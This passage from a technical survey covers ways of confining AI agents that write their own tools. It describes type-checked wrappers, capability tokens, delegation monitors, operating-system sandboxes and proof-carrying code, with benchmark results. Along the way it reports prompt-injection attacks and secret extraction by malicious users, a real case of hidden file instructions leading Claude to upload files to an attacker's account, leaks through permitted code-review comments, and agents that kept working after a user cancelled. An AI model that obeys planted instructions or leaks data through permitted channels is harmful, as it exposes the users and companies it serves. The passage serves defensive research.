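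| Model | Wrapper | Secure, planted instructions | Secure, malicious users | Secure, all trials | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 100% | 81.8% | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | On | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Off | 97.5% | 27.3% | 91.6% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, Claude revealed secrets to two malicious users and MiniMax to eight. Planted instructions succeeded only three times, all against MiniMax, so that part of the test was too easy to show much about the wrapper. The compiler is a better reason to trust the wrapper, because it applies the same rule whatever the model has been persuaded to write.

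Surprisingly, Claude completed more tasks with the protection on. Odersky and colleagues suggest that their setup may explain this. Without the wrapper, Claude often ran out of time or turns, and sometimes stopped to warn the user about a planted instruction.

They also adapted all four areas of AgentDojo. Across two models, one of 1,926 attacks counted as successful, and it was the same kind of false alarm as in CaMeL's tests. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted reviews in which an attacker had recommended a different hotel. The reviews were meant for the user, so no forbidden flow took place.

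Task completion on AgentDojo varied widely. TACIT completed 52.9% of office tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini, against 81.4% in CaMeL's published results. It completed 64.3% of travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 1.4% for CaMeL. The results are weak evidence about confidentiality because, in this version, the functions for sending emails and money declare no capabilities, and the agent is told that side effects inside `map` happen immediately. The test seems to measure how well TACIT hides untrusted text from the agent rather than whether it stops secrets from leaking.

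Writing Scala didn't seem to make agents worse at their work. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models completed 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more tasks with typed code than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 fell from 43.3% to 41.7%, a difference of five problems. Odersky and colleagues think agents are more used to solving such problems with shell commands.

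Compile errors were uncommon in τ²-bench. Depending on the model and task area, 0.3% to 7.9% of the pieces of code needed another attempt, and those usually passed after one or two retries. Compiling took less than a second. But the τ²-bench tools involved no wrapped data, so agents might need more attempts when their code has to handle it.

### Language-based agent control

TACIT checks the code that an agent submits, but the program that runs the agent can be in any language. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses one type system to check the whole application. Its library, ELBA, is for Haskell, where a function's type shows whether it can do anything besides calculate a result.

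A developer calls the model through a function named `agent`, giving it a prompt, a list of tools and the type of result that the surrounding program expects. ELBA then does the following:

1. It asks the model for a Haskell program of that type.
2. It checks the program, and if there is a type error, it sends the error back to the model for another attempt.
3. It runs the program once it passes, and returns the result.

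The expected type limits what the agent's program can do. If a developer builds a calculator and asks for a whole number, the program can't read files or use the network, even if a user tells the model to delete everything on the server. A developer who wants the agent to do more can define a type that allows only specific operations. Haskell's safe mode excludes the few language features that can hide side effects from the types.

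Types can also restrict where data comes from. In one test, agents compiled bibliographies, and the type of the output function accepted only entries fetched from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. None of their 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with web search got 19 out of 1,002 wrong.

The program the model writes can call `agent` again, for example to decide what to do after seeing a search result. Haskell infers the expected type from where the call appears, so the sub-agent has the same limits as its parent. The parent can impose stricter limits but can't loosen them. A self-written tool therefore can't gain permissions by calling another model.

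### Run-time labels through LIO

For information flow, ELBA reuses LIO, a Haskell library whose designers have published proofs of its guarantees. LIO keeps one current label for each computation. Reading data raises the current label to include the data's label, and writing succeeds only if the destination may receive data with the current label. LIO makes these checks while the program runs.

With suitable functions for reading and publishing, the bad version of Thursday's task might look like this:

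```
badPage :: DC ()
badPage = do
  rows <- readTable "payroll.csv"
  publish (show (average "salary" rows))
```

The type `DC ()` means that the program may act only through LIO. This program has that type, so it passes the type check. When it reads the payroll, the current label rises to H. LIO then stops it at `publish`, because the website may receive only public data. So the type checker ensures that the program can't avoid LIO, and LIO checks the use of the payroll at run time. By the time LIO stops the program, earlier steps have already run, whereas TACIT would reject the corresponding program before it started.

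The advantage is that labels can depend on what the program actually reads. If it read the survey, the current label would stay at L and the page would go out. However, a single current label causes label creep, so a program that has read the payroll can't publish even the survey average. LIO's `toLabeled` function can avoid this by running part of a program separately and returning the result in a labelled wrapper, which leaves the main program's label unchanged.

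A sub-agent can also run inside `toLabeled`. Unlike the quarantined models in FIDES and CaMeL, it can still call tools after reading untrusted or secret data, subject to LIO's checks.

### ELBA's results and its theorem

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. Whenever a model reads untrusted data, their policy lowers the model's privileges to those of the data's source. The table shows how many tasks each system completed when there were no attacks.

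| Model | ELBA, no policy | ELBA, with policy | CaMeL, no policy | CaMeL, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

With policies on, ELBA completed 1.5 to 2 times as many tasks as CaMeL, but it failed about four in ten of the tasks it could complete without a policy. A gap of a few tasks out of 21 could be partly luck, but ELBA also led when the researchers combined each task with five attacks. In one set, with Opus 4.7, it completed 52 of 105 cases, compared with 24 for CaMeL.

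The standard attacks couldn't show whether the policies improve security, because the models resisted all of them in both systems, even without policies. So Zhou and colleagues simulated the worst case. Whenever a sub-agent read a planted instruction, they removed its real task and left only the attacker's text as its prompt. Without policies, between 16% and 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

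With policies, none of the 2,940 attacks succeeded. The benchmark counted 29 as successes because the agent had opened a certain web address, but the researchers reviewed these by hand and found that no data had leaked. Under attack, the policies reduced the share of tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%.

Type errors were rarely a problem for ELBA either. It needed 0.13 retries per run on average, and the model failed to produce a valid program in only 0.26% of runs. Retries for type errors happen before the rejected program calls any tools. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL overall, mostly because it calls a model again after reading new data.

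A language may guarantee a property of the visible actions of every program of a given type. Zhou and colleagues also prove that any such guarantee still holds after adding `agent` calls to the language, provided that every generated program passes the type check before it runs. The proof replaces each `agent` call with an ordinary function that asks a model for code, checks the code and runs it. It uses induction on how deeply the calls are nested, because the generated code may contain further calls.

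The proof holds for any program the model returns, so it doesn't rely on the model behaving well. It adds no protection that the language lacked before. If a developer gives `publish` the wrong label, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will follow the wrong policy. The proof also relies on existing work on LIO for noninterference rather than proving it anew.

### What typed tools cost

A company would have to rewrite its Python tools before either system could check them. Models are trained on far less Scala and Haskell than Python, and on almost no code that uses Scala's capability types. These types are still experimental, and VirtusLab's *Safe Scala* says safe mode is available only in the compiler's nightly test builds.

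The low retry rates suggest that models can cope with unfamiliar types, at least when the prompt includes examples. More demanding methods may be harder. *TypePilot* (2025) found that models couldn't use Stainless, a verifier for Scala code, without help. It also found that guiding models to use Scala's ordinary types made their code safer. Models have improved a lot since then, so the Stainless result may be out of date.

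A tool can pass the check and still give the wrong answer. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, models often followed a scanner's warning even when the task required the behaviour it flagged, which broke the program. An agent that rewrites a payroll tool to satisfy a compiler could likewise produce one that leaks nothing but calculates the wrong average, so the company still needs ordinary tests.

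Somebody also has to write the typed interfaces to files, websites and other services. Odersky and colleagues needed about 1,000 lines of Scala for the parts that all agents can share, and a few hundred more for each area of τ²-bench. They say this is comparable to the tool descriptions agents need anyway, and a model can help draft it. But people have to review the interfaces carefully, because the guarantee depends on them. If the function that posts to a website didn't declare that it uses the network, the compiler would treat it as pure and allow it inside `map`.

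The same applies to library code that the compiler takes on trust. A library might store earlier results to save time, which technically breaks the rules for pure functions. TACIT lets a programmer mark such code as safe so that the compiler accepts it unchecked. If the code contains a mistake, every tool that uses the library could leak information. The trusted model also must not carry secret text from one request to the next, which types can't ensure.

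Type checking doesn't cover other programs that a tool starts. If an agent can run an outside command that opens the payroll file, the output returns to the agent as ordinary text, with no wrapper. TACIT limits agents to a list of approved commands and has a stricter setting that blocks common file commands, but it can't check what an approved command does. Odersky and colleagues recommend also running outside commands in a sandbox.

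## Capabilities and sandboxes

TACIT and ELBA can check only tools written in Scala or Haskell, whereas a sandbox can confine a tool in any language, including an ordinary Python script. Capabilities work inside a program and can limit one tool at a time.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

Most programs run with all the permissions of the account that starts them. To open a file, a program supplies the file's name, and the operating system checks whether the account may read it. Security researchers call this ambient authority. The average_column tool relies on it, because its first argument is a file path.

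Ambient authority can lead a program to misuse its permissions by mistake. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler that could write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held the system's billing file. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. That user had no right to change the file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. An agent that obeys an instruction planted in an email makes the same mistake, because it uses its owner's permissions on behalf of an outsider.

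With capabilities, a program can use only the resources it has been given. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, applies this to the compiler. A launcher with limited permissions opens the debugging file and passes the compiler the open file rather than its name. The launcher can't open the billing file, so the compiler never receives it.

In the same way, average_column could take an open file instead of a path. In ordinary Python this would not restrict hostile code, which could ignore the argument and open the payroll by name. A capability system has to prevent that. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argued in *Capability Myths Demolished* that pure capability systems are much better than access lists at avoiding confused deputies and at giving each program only the access it needs. They also rejected the common belief that capabilities can't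 be revoked once they are handed out.

Recent designs aim to give agents only the permissions a task needs. In a small test, *AgentCap* (2026) issued only the four capabilities a task required, instead of the eight that ambient authority would have given, and the agent could still do all its legitimate work. In another test, AgentCap blocked three malicious calls that ambient authority allowed. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) argues that permissions should fit the current task instead of lasting as long as a session or sandbox. In its system, a language model drafts a short-lived set of permissions, and a deterministic checker validates the set before the agent can affect anything.

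### Delegation that only narrows authority

Agents often pass part of a task to another agent. If the second agent could get permissions that the first one lacked, the limits on the first would mean little. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, give a precise rule for preventing this. Each grant lists its holder, a purpose, the labels of data the holder may handle, the permitted operations and sinks, and how many further times the holder may delegate (the depth). An agent can create a new grant, marked ′ here, only if

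purpose′ ⪯ purpose, labels′ ⊆ labels, operations′ ⊆ operations, sinks′ ⊆ sinks and depth′ < depth

where ⪯ means that the new purpose is the same as the old one or a part of it. Suppose an agent may summarise a confidential contract and send the result to the user or to an internal system. It can give a second agent permission to format the text and reply to the user. If it tries to add an outside website to the second agent's sinks, the monitor rejects the grant before the second agent starts. Since no step can add a sink, the last agent in a chain can't reach one that the user's original grant left out. Revoking a grant also cancels every grant that came from it. Each check takes about one or two microseconds.

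Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the monitor with small open models that readily followed injected instructions. Two of the models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and the monitor blocked every one. In a separate test, a fixed list of permitted destinations stopped as many leaks to outsiders as the monitor did. However, the list allowed all ten actions in which an agent either kept working after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination.

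These results depend on the original grant. When the researchers added one unnecessary web address to it, the monitor allowed 30 of the 45 attacks.

### How L3M turns a grant into tokens

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies narrowing permissions to agents that write their own tools. L3M is a runtime that researchers at Amazon wrote in Lean 4, a language in which programmers can also prove theorems about their code. Their threat model assumes that an outsider controls the model's next tool calls, and they examine what those calls could do.

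The path from a grant to an action has five steps:

1. A person writes the first agent's grant, which covers matters such as the web hosts it may contact and whether it may start other agents.
2. When the agent starts, L3M creates one token for each kind of access in the grant. The file token carries the folders the agent may use, and the network token carries the permitted hosts.
3. L3M offers the model only the tools that those tokens cover. An agent with no network token never sees the tool for fetching web pages.
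4. Every operation on files, the network or the code repository takes the matching token as an argument. A tool without the token cannot even express the call.
5. Just before the action, L3M checks the token's scope again. This catches problems that appear only at run time, such as a link inside a permitted folder that leads outside it.

A checker examines every build of L3M. It rejects code that constructs a token outside the module that defines that token's type, and code that accesses the operating system from outside a short list of approved modules.

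An agent can start another agent only with a grant that lies within its own. If it asks for more, L3M rejects the request instead of reducing it to fit. The parent also lends the child a limited number of model calls. No agent can change its own grant.

### Three checks on a self-written tool

An agent adds a tool to L3M by saving a Lean program in its own folder. The next time the agent starts, L3M makes three checks:

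1. **Restricted form.** The file must contain a single expression. It can't use unsafe functions, construct tokens or assume unproved axioms. L3M checks the shape of the code before the compiler interprets it fully, because interpreting source code can itself run code.
2. **Type.** The program must have the type `ToolProgram`. This gives it access to eleven classes of operation, such as reading files and using the network, and no other route to the outside. The program has to declare which classes it uses, and the compiler rejects it if it uses any others.
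3. **Declared effects.** L3M must allow agent-written programs to use every declared class, and the agent's own tokens must cover them all. Otherwise, L3M doesn't offer the tool to the model.

When the tool runs, it receives tokens from the agent's grant and can't make more. It can't open a shell or call the model directly. If the agent may start other agents, the tool may too, but the new agents' grants must lie within the original agent's grant. The tool can therefore reach only what its author could already reach.

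An L3M version of average_column would declare only that it reads files, so a person could tell without reading the rest of the code that it can't publish anything. The model writes the declaration, but the compiler enforces it, so it is much more reliable than the description a model normally attaches to its tool.

The files a tool can read depend on the tokens the agent holds when it runs the tool, not on the tool's declaration, so average_column could read the payroll whenever the agent could. If a person later gave the agent access to more folders, its old tools would presumably get the same access. The tools stay with the agent that wrote them or with copies of that agent, and a copy's grant is no wider than the original's.

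### What Lean proves about L3M

Eisenach and colleagues separate the theorems from the claims that rest on tests or on trusted software.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A file tool can't name a path that climbs out of the agent's folders | Proved for the text of the path; run-time checks cover links |
| L3M creates a token only if the grant provides for it | Proved |
| A new agent's grant lies within its parent's | Proved for the moment the new agent starts |
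| An admitted tool uses only approved functions | Proved for the functions it names directly |
| Nobody can forge a token | Enforced when L3M is built, not proved |
| The three checks together confine a malicious tool | Argued and tested, not proved |

The last claim matters most for self-written tools. It is plausible because a program whose type includes no network operation has no obvious way to reach the network. But no theorem rules out harm from a malicious source file while Lean loads it. The guarantees also depend on Lean's compiler, the Linux kernel, six small C files and several other programs.

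The guarantee is weaker for a whole tree of agents than for a single parent and child. A later grant must stay within the permissions of the agent that issues it, but it may exceed those of other agents above the recipient. The theorem for the tree doesn't cover grants that a person changes afterwards, and no theorem covers a complete session.

### L3M's results and the cost of review

L3M lets an agent use a tool without review if the runtime can undo the tool's effects or if tokens limit what the tool can reach. Shell commands meet neither condition, so by default a second model reviews them. Eisenach and colleagues measured how these restrictions affect performance on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work in a command-line environment. Claude Opus 5 had three attempts at each task. The table shows the share of tasks it solved at least once and the average number of model calls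 and tokens used in successful attempts.

| Set-up | Tasks solved | Model calls | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 |
| L3M with shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 |
| L3M with shell, review, disputed calls approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.10 |
| L3M with shell, review, disputed calls rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 |
| L3M without shell | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 |
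| L3M without shell or self-written tools | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 |

Without a shell, the agent solved about two thirds as many tasks as it did with one, and less reliably, with 18 successful attempts compared with 34. Self-written tools made little difference, as the gap between 24.3% and 27.0% is one task out of 37. However, the prompt didn't particularly encourage the agent to write them.

L3M also did much worse than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Eisenach and colleagues point out they had not yet tuned L3M's prompts or tool descriptions. Claude Code's shell could also reach the network, which L3M's sandboxed shell cannot.

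Each reviewed call added about 2.6 model calls and a median of 8.6 seconds. Around 90% of shell calls ended with a verdict of "safe". The agent switched to a safer tool in about 6% of reviewed calls and withdrew another 2%. The two models failed to agree on 2.4%, which L3M would normally refer to a person. Review had no clear effect on the number of tasks solved, so its main drawback is the extra computation. These runs covered only ordinary work, so they don't show how often the reviewer would catch a harmful command. Eisenach and colleagues treat review as an extra defence and rely on the tokens to enforce the boundary.

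### Operating-system sandboxes

A program opens files, contacts websites and starts other programs through system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox can restrict these calls whatever language the program is written in. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why this works better than checking an agent's commands. Once a command starts another program, the agent's software can no longer monitor what that program does, but the operating system's rules still apply to it.

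*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for agent code on Linux. Its file rules list the folders a program may read or change. If the list includes the survey folder but not the payroll, average_column can't open the payroll, whatever path it receives.

Sandlock's network rules list the destinations a program may contact. Sandlock looks up each website's IP address once, when the program starts, so later DNS changes can't redirect the program. It can also limit a program to particular pages and types of request. For encrypted connections, this second limit works only if the program accepts a certificate that lets Sandlock inspect the traffic.

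A system-call filter refuses some calls outright. A supervisor outside the sandbox decides whether to allow a call when the decision depends on the call's details. For network requests, the supervisor copies the destination, checks the copy and uses it to connect, so the program can't change the destination after the check.

Programs in Sandlock still share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let a program escape. gVisor reduces this risk by putting a second kernel, which runs as ordinary software, between the program and the host. A small virtual machine (microVM), such as the widely used Firecracker, isolates the program further by giving it its own kernel on simulated hardware. NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation for agents because they run arbitrary code by design. Wang and Zheng also prefer microVMs when hostile users share a machine.

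WebAssembly is a compact instruction format, originally for web browsers, in which a program has its own memory and can call only the functions that its host supplies. If the host supplies no function for opening files, the program can't open any. This closely resembles a capability system. Wang and Zheng mention a system called MVVM that deploys agents in WebAssembly.

### What sandboxes cost

Wang and Zheng give these approximate start-up times.

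| Sandbox | Start-up time | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | Shared with host |
| firejail or bubblewrap | 30 ms | Shared with host |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | Separate |
| gVisor | 200 ms | Second kernel in software |
| Docker, without administrator rights | 300 ms | Shared with host |

The start-up benchmark by Sandlock's developers covers only Sandlock and Docker, so the other figures are rougher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that E2B, a hosted service that uses Firecracker, starts a microVM in under 200 ms.

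Loading the software that a tool needs can take far longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sandbox took 17.4 seconds to get ready when it had to download an image with three common Python packages. Downloading and unpacking the layer with the packages took 15.0 of those seconds. When the packages were already on disk, importing one took 1.0 to 7.3 seconds, depending on the package and whether it had been compiled in advance. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of memory made after the import, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

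Preparing the right snapshot is difficult when an agent keeps writing new code. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. Some systems prepare a snapshot for each known function. This approach should suit a saved tool better than new code.

Running code inside a sandbox adds little overhead by comparison. In Wang and Zheng's tests, the Redis database ran as fast in Sandlock as outside it, and at about 76% of that speed in Docker. Sandlock's more detailed network checks added 35 microseconds to a short exchange of messages, which is negligible next to the time a language model call takes. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each container used about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at its peak. A server with 2 TB of memory could run 512 of them using 5% of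 it.

### Current practice at Anthropic and NVIDIA

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a different sandbox for each of three products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last only for the session. Claude Code runs on the user's computer and is sandboxed with the operating system's own tools, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Claude Cowork, which is for general office work, runs code in a full virtual machine because many of its users couldn't judge whether a shell command is safe.

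Claude Code originally relied on asking users for permission. They approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the requests piled up. Sandboxing reduced the requests by 84%.

According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a guide to Claude Code, commands in the sandbox can by default change files only in the current working folder and its subfolders, but they can read the whole computer except for certain blocked folders. A payroll tool written by an agent could therefore read the payroll unless the user blocked access, and the network rules would then be the main barrier to sending the data out. A proxy outside the sandbox allows connections only to approved domains, but it doesn't inspect encrypted traffic.

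Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Its built-in file tools use a separate permission system. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, though a company can change this setting.

NVIDIA's security team considers three controls essential: blocking connections to arbitrary websites, blocking changes to files outside the workspace, and blocking changes to the agent's configuration files. The third is awkward for agents that write tools, because NVIDIA includes files that control skills and says that only the user should edit them, by hand. On a strict reading, this would forbid Hermes's default behaviour of writing its own skills without approval. NVIDIA also recommends rebuilding sandboxes regularly so that old code and secrets don't accumulate, but a tool library is meant to accumulate code.

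NVIDIA's OpenShell, a runtime in early preview for agents that learn new skills, enforces its policy outside the agent. It can let an agent install a verified skill while stopping it from running an unreviewed program. NVIDIA says OpenShell fixes the file rules when it creates a sandbox but lets operators change the network rules during a run.

Sandboxes do sometimes fail, and Anthropic says that established isolation software has been dependable while the weakest parts have been those it built itself.

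### Permitted data and permitted destinations

A sandbox can work perfectly and still let confidential data out, because it limits what a tool can access but not what the tool does with data it may read. An agent with permission to read the payroll and contact the company's web host could still cause Thursday's leak. L3M has the same limitation. It would run without review a tool that both reads files and contacts permitted websites, because its tokens limit each kind of access separately.

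Anthropic describes a real example from Claude Cowork, which has to contact Anthropic's own web service, so the service was on the list of approved destinations. Outside researchers showed that hidden instructions in a file could get Claude to upload other files to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic now blocks requests to the service that don't carry the session's own credentials. This closes that route, but it required a rule about which account receives the data as well as which website.

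*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem that involved no attacker. A user asked an agent to copy a configuration file into a new project and later to publish the project on GitHub. The file contained a private key, so two reasonable requests together leaked it. A fixed sandbox could prevent this only by blocking all network access.

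Their own system analyses each tool's code for effects such as writing files or using the network, then sets new limits before every call. Once the project contained the key, the system could hide the file or turn off the network. The researchers tested a harmless and a harmful version of each of three scenarios. Their system made the right decision in all six cases, compared with three for a fixed sandbox. But they assumed a correct policy was available before each call, which requires someone or something to have already identified this file as sensitive.

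Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a more general result about monitors that check who is acting, the purpose, the data labels, the operation and the destination, but not the content or amount of data. If such a monitor allows a harmless message to a public destination, it must also allow a secret message that looks the same in all those respects. In one set of longer conversations, nine of 45 attacks leaked data with their monitor in place, down from 38 without it. All nine leaks went through public code-review comments, which the agent had permission to write.

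The proof assumes that the secret message can carry the same labels as the harmless one. In some of the researchers' tests, the agent declares the labels of its own messages and can leave out a label. A runtime that attaches correct labels itself could tell the two messages apart. The researchers also tried scanning outgoing messages for known secrets, which stopped every leak in their tests of complete workflows. However, the agents finished only 20% of the harmless tasks, because many of those tasks involved sending confidential data to people allowed to see it.

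### Separating private data from network access

One remedy is to give no single program or agent access to both the private data and the network. In Wang and Zheng's design, a task can run as a series of sandboxes. One reads the private file without network access. Another can contact a website but can't open the file, and receives only what the first sandbox passes to it.

Eisenach and colleagues divide the work between two agents. The private agent can read a project's source code but has no network token, while the researcher can search the web but can't see the project. They communicate only by messages. For example, the private agent might ask for recent work on a technique and get a summary back. The limit on network access also applies to tools that the private agent writes later, because none of them can get a network token either.

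For the payroll page, one agent could calculate the average and another could publish the page. The second agent would never see individual salaries unless the first one sent them. Separating the agents reduces the possible leaks to one channel, which is easier to inspect or limit. The average would still have to pass between them, and the separation doesn't determine whether the company should publish it. Eisenach and colleagues also derive a bound on how much information messages of a fixed size can leak, but L3M doesn't yet enforce it.

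L3M uses a stricter version for building software in containers. One stage downloads the necessary packages before it has access to any private code. Later stages can read the code but have no network access. Lean proves that an accepted plan never restores network access after a stage has used private data, but L3M relies on the container software to follow the plan.

Separation makes some work harder. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that a legitimate step often needs private data, outside content and network access at once. Somebody then has to divide the step into parts that don't need all three, and Sandlock enforces the division without checking that it makes sense. In L3M's container builds, an agent that discovers a missing package after opening the private code can't go back online for it and needs a new plan. L3M also doesn't require separation, so a person can still give one agent both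 kinds of access. Neither paper measures how many tasks fail or how much extra time and computation agents need when their work is divided.

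## Proof-carrying code

A sandbox has to check a program's actions every time the program runs. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that whoever supplies a program also supply a formal proof that it obeys the recipient's rules. The recipient checks the proof once and can then run the program at full speed without further checks.

The recipient doesn't need to trust the program's author or know how the author found the proof. That would suit tools written by a language model, but the original work dealt with memory safety, and confidentiality is harder to prove.

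### From a policy to a checked proof

Necula and Lee wanted an operating system's kernel to run small programs supplied by users. Code inside the kernel can damage the whole machine if it writes to the wrong memory address. Their scheme has five steps:

1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. It contains a precondition (what the kernel guarantees when it calls the program), the rules of logic that a proof may use, and a generator that turns any program into a logical formula.
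2. The producer runs the generator on the compiled program. If the resulting formula is true, the program can never make a forbidden memory access.
3. The producer finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to the program.
4. The kernel runs the generator on the program it received and checks that the attached proof really proves that formula.
5. If the check succeeds, the kernel runs the program. Otherwise it refuses.

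In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user. Each entry has a tag and, eight bytes later, a piece of data. A user's program may read both, but it may change the data only if the tag isn't zero. If a is the address of the entry and m[a] is what memory holds there, the precondition is

read(a) ∧ read(a + 8) ∧ (m[a] ≠ 0 ⇒ write(a + 8))

A simplified version of the user's program adds one to the data when this is allowed:

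```
if memory[a] != 0:
    memory[a + 8] = memory[a + 8] + 1
```

The generator works backwards from the last instruction. For every read it adds the condition that the program may read that address, and for every write that the program may write there. At a branch, it requires each side's conditions only for the cases in which the program takes that side. The result is

for all a and m: precondition ⇒ read(a) ∧ (m[a] ≠ 0 ⇒ read(a + 8) ∧ write(a + 8))

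This is easy to prove because every part follows from the precondition. If the programmer had forgotten the `if`, the formula would require write(a + 8) whatever the tag was, and no proof would exist.

An attacker can't get unsafe code accepted by altering the program on its way to the kernel. The altered program normally produces a different formula, which the old proof doesn't fit. If the proof still fits, the altered program is safe too. A digital signature offers less assurance because it shows only who supplied the program.

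The kernel has to trust the policy, the generator and the proof checker. The checker was about five pages of C code. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula used the same checker with a different set of rules to show that a hand-written assembly function respected the data types of the language ML. He also proved that any program accepted under those rules reads only valid memory.

### The packet-filter experiment

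Necula and Lee's main test used packet filters, small programs in the kernel that examine each incoming network packet and determine whether to deliver it to an application. Under their policy, a filter could read only the packet and a small working area, write only to the working area, and jump only forwards, which guarantees that it finishes. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language.

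| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code, and checking one took less than 30 KB of memory. The reported times come from a 175 MHz processor, so they would be far shorter today.

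The researchers then ran the filters on a recording of 200,000 packets. The proof-carrying filters were about ten times faster than the standard method at the time, which interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran. They were also about 25% faster than filters with safety checks inserted into their code. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 compared with the inserted checks. At the roughly 1,000 packets per second on the researchers' network, this would take about one second and 28 seconds, respectively.

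Finding the proofs was harder than checking them. Necula and Lee's simple theorem prover needed 5 to 10 seconds per filter, and at first it sometimes got stuck until a person added a fact about arithmetic. The filters also had no loops. To prove a loop safe, somebody has to supply an invariant, a statement that holds on every pass through the loop. For a 39-instruction checksum routine, Necula and Lee had to write the invariant by hand, and they considered this the main obstacle to automatic proofs for general programs. Even average_column has a loop, because it adds up a column of numbers.

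Proof size could also be a problem, because a proof can in principle grow exponentially with the length of the program, especially if the program has many conditions in a row. A producer who can't find a proof can instead add a run-time check to the program to make the difficult fact easy to prove.

None of these proofs would have prevented Thursday's leak. A tool can use only valid memory addresses and still publish the payroll average.

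### Why confidentiality involves two runs

One run can show that a program breaks a memory rule, because the forbidden read or write happens during that run, but it is not enough to show a breach of confidentiality. Suppose a tool with access to the payroll publishes the number 50,000. That number might be the average salary, or it might be a constant in the code. To find out, one has to run the tool again with different salaries.

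Noninterference compares two runs of a program. Necula's generator produces a formula about a single run, so the formula can't express this comparison directly.

Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, avoid this problem by joining the program to a copy of itself in which every variable has a new name. A single run of the combined program then contains two runs of the original, so an ordinary proof method can handle the claim that if the two copies start with equal public inputs, they end with equal public outputs.

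For example, the previous type-checking rule rejects a program that stores a salary in `report` and then overwrites it with a fixed sentence, although the public never sees the salary. The combined program is

```
report  = salary
report  = "See our careers page"
report2 = salary2
report2 = "See our careers page"
```

At the end, `report` and `report2` are equal whatever the two salaries are, so a proof exists and the recipient can accept the program. The method also handles implicit flows. If a program publishes "under 100,000" or "100,000 or more" depending on the salary, the two copies give different answers for salaries of 80,000 and 120,000, so no proof exists.

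The same reasoning distinguishes the two uses of average_column. Both copies receive the same rows from the public survey and must compute the same average, but their payroll rows can differ, so their payroll averages can too.

This precision can make a proof hard to find. Alastair Reid points out in his reading notes on the paper, *Secure information flow by self composition* (2019), that the method, unlike type checking, is often undecidable, meaning that no automatic procedure can settle every case. Loops are especially difficult because a prover may have to work out exactly what each copy computes before it can show that the results agree. Later researchers therefore combined self-composition with type checking.

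### A proved checker for Java bytecode

Barthe, Pichardie and Rezk (2007), in *A Certified Lightweight Non-interference Java Bytecode Verifier*, built a type checker for confidentiality and proved once, in the proof assistant Coq, that every program it accepts satisfies noninterference, so each program doesn't need a new proof. The checker works on bytecode, the compiled form in which people usually distribute Java programs, so the recipient doesn't need the source code.

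Implicit flows are harder to find in bytecode than in source code. In source code, a condition visibly encloses the lines that depend on it, but bytecode has only jumps between instructions. Errors, which can also leak information, add more branches.

The producer therefore runs three analyses and attaches the results to the program. The first works out which errors and branches can really occur. Another finds the instructions that depend on each branch, and the last assigns labels to the program's values and to each point in the code. The recipient has a checker for each set of results. If P is the program, the main theorem has the form

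errors(P) ∧ branches(P) ∧ labels(P) ⟹ noninterference(P)

where each term on the left means that the attached results are correct or pass their check.

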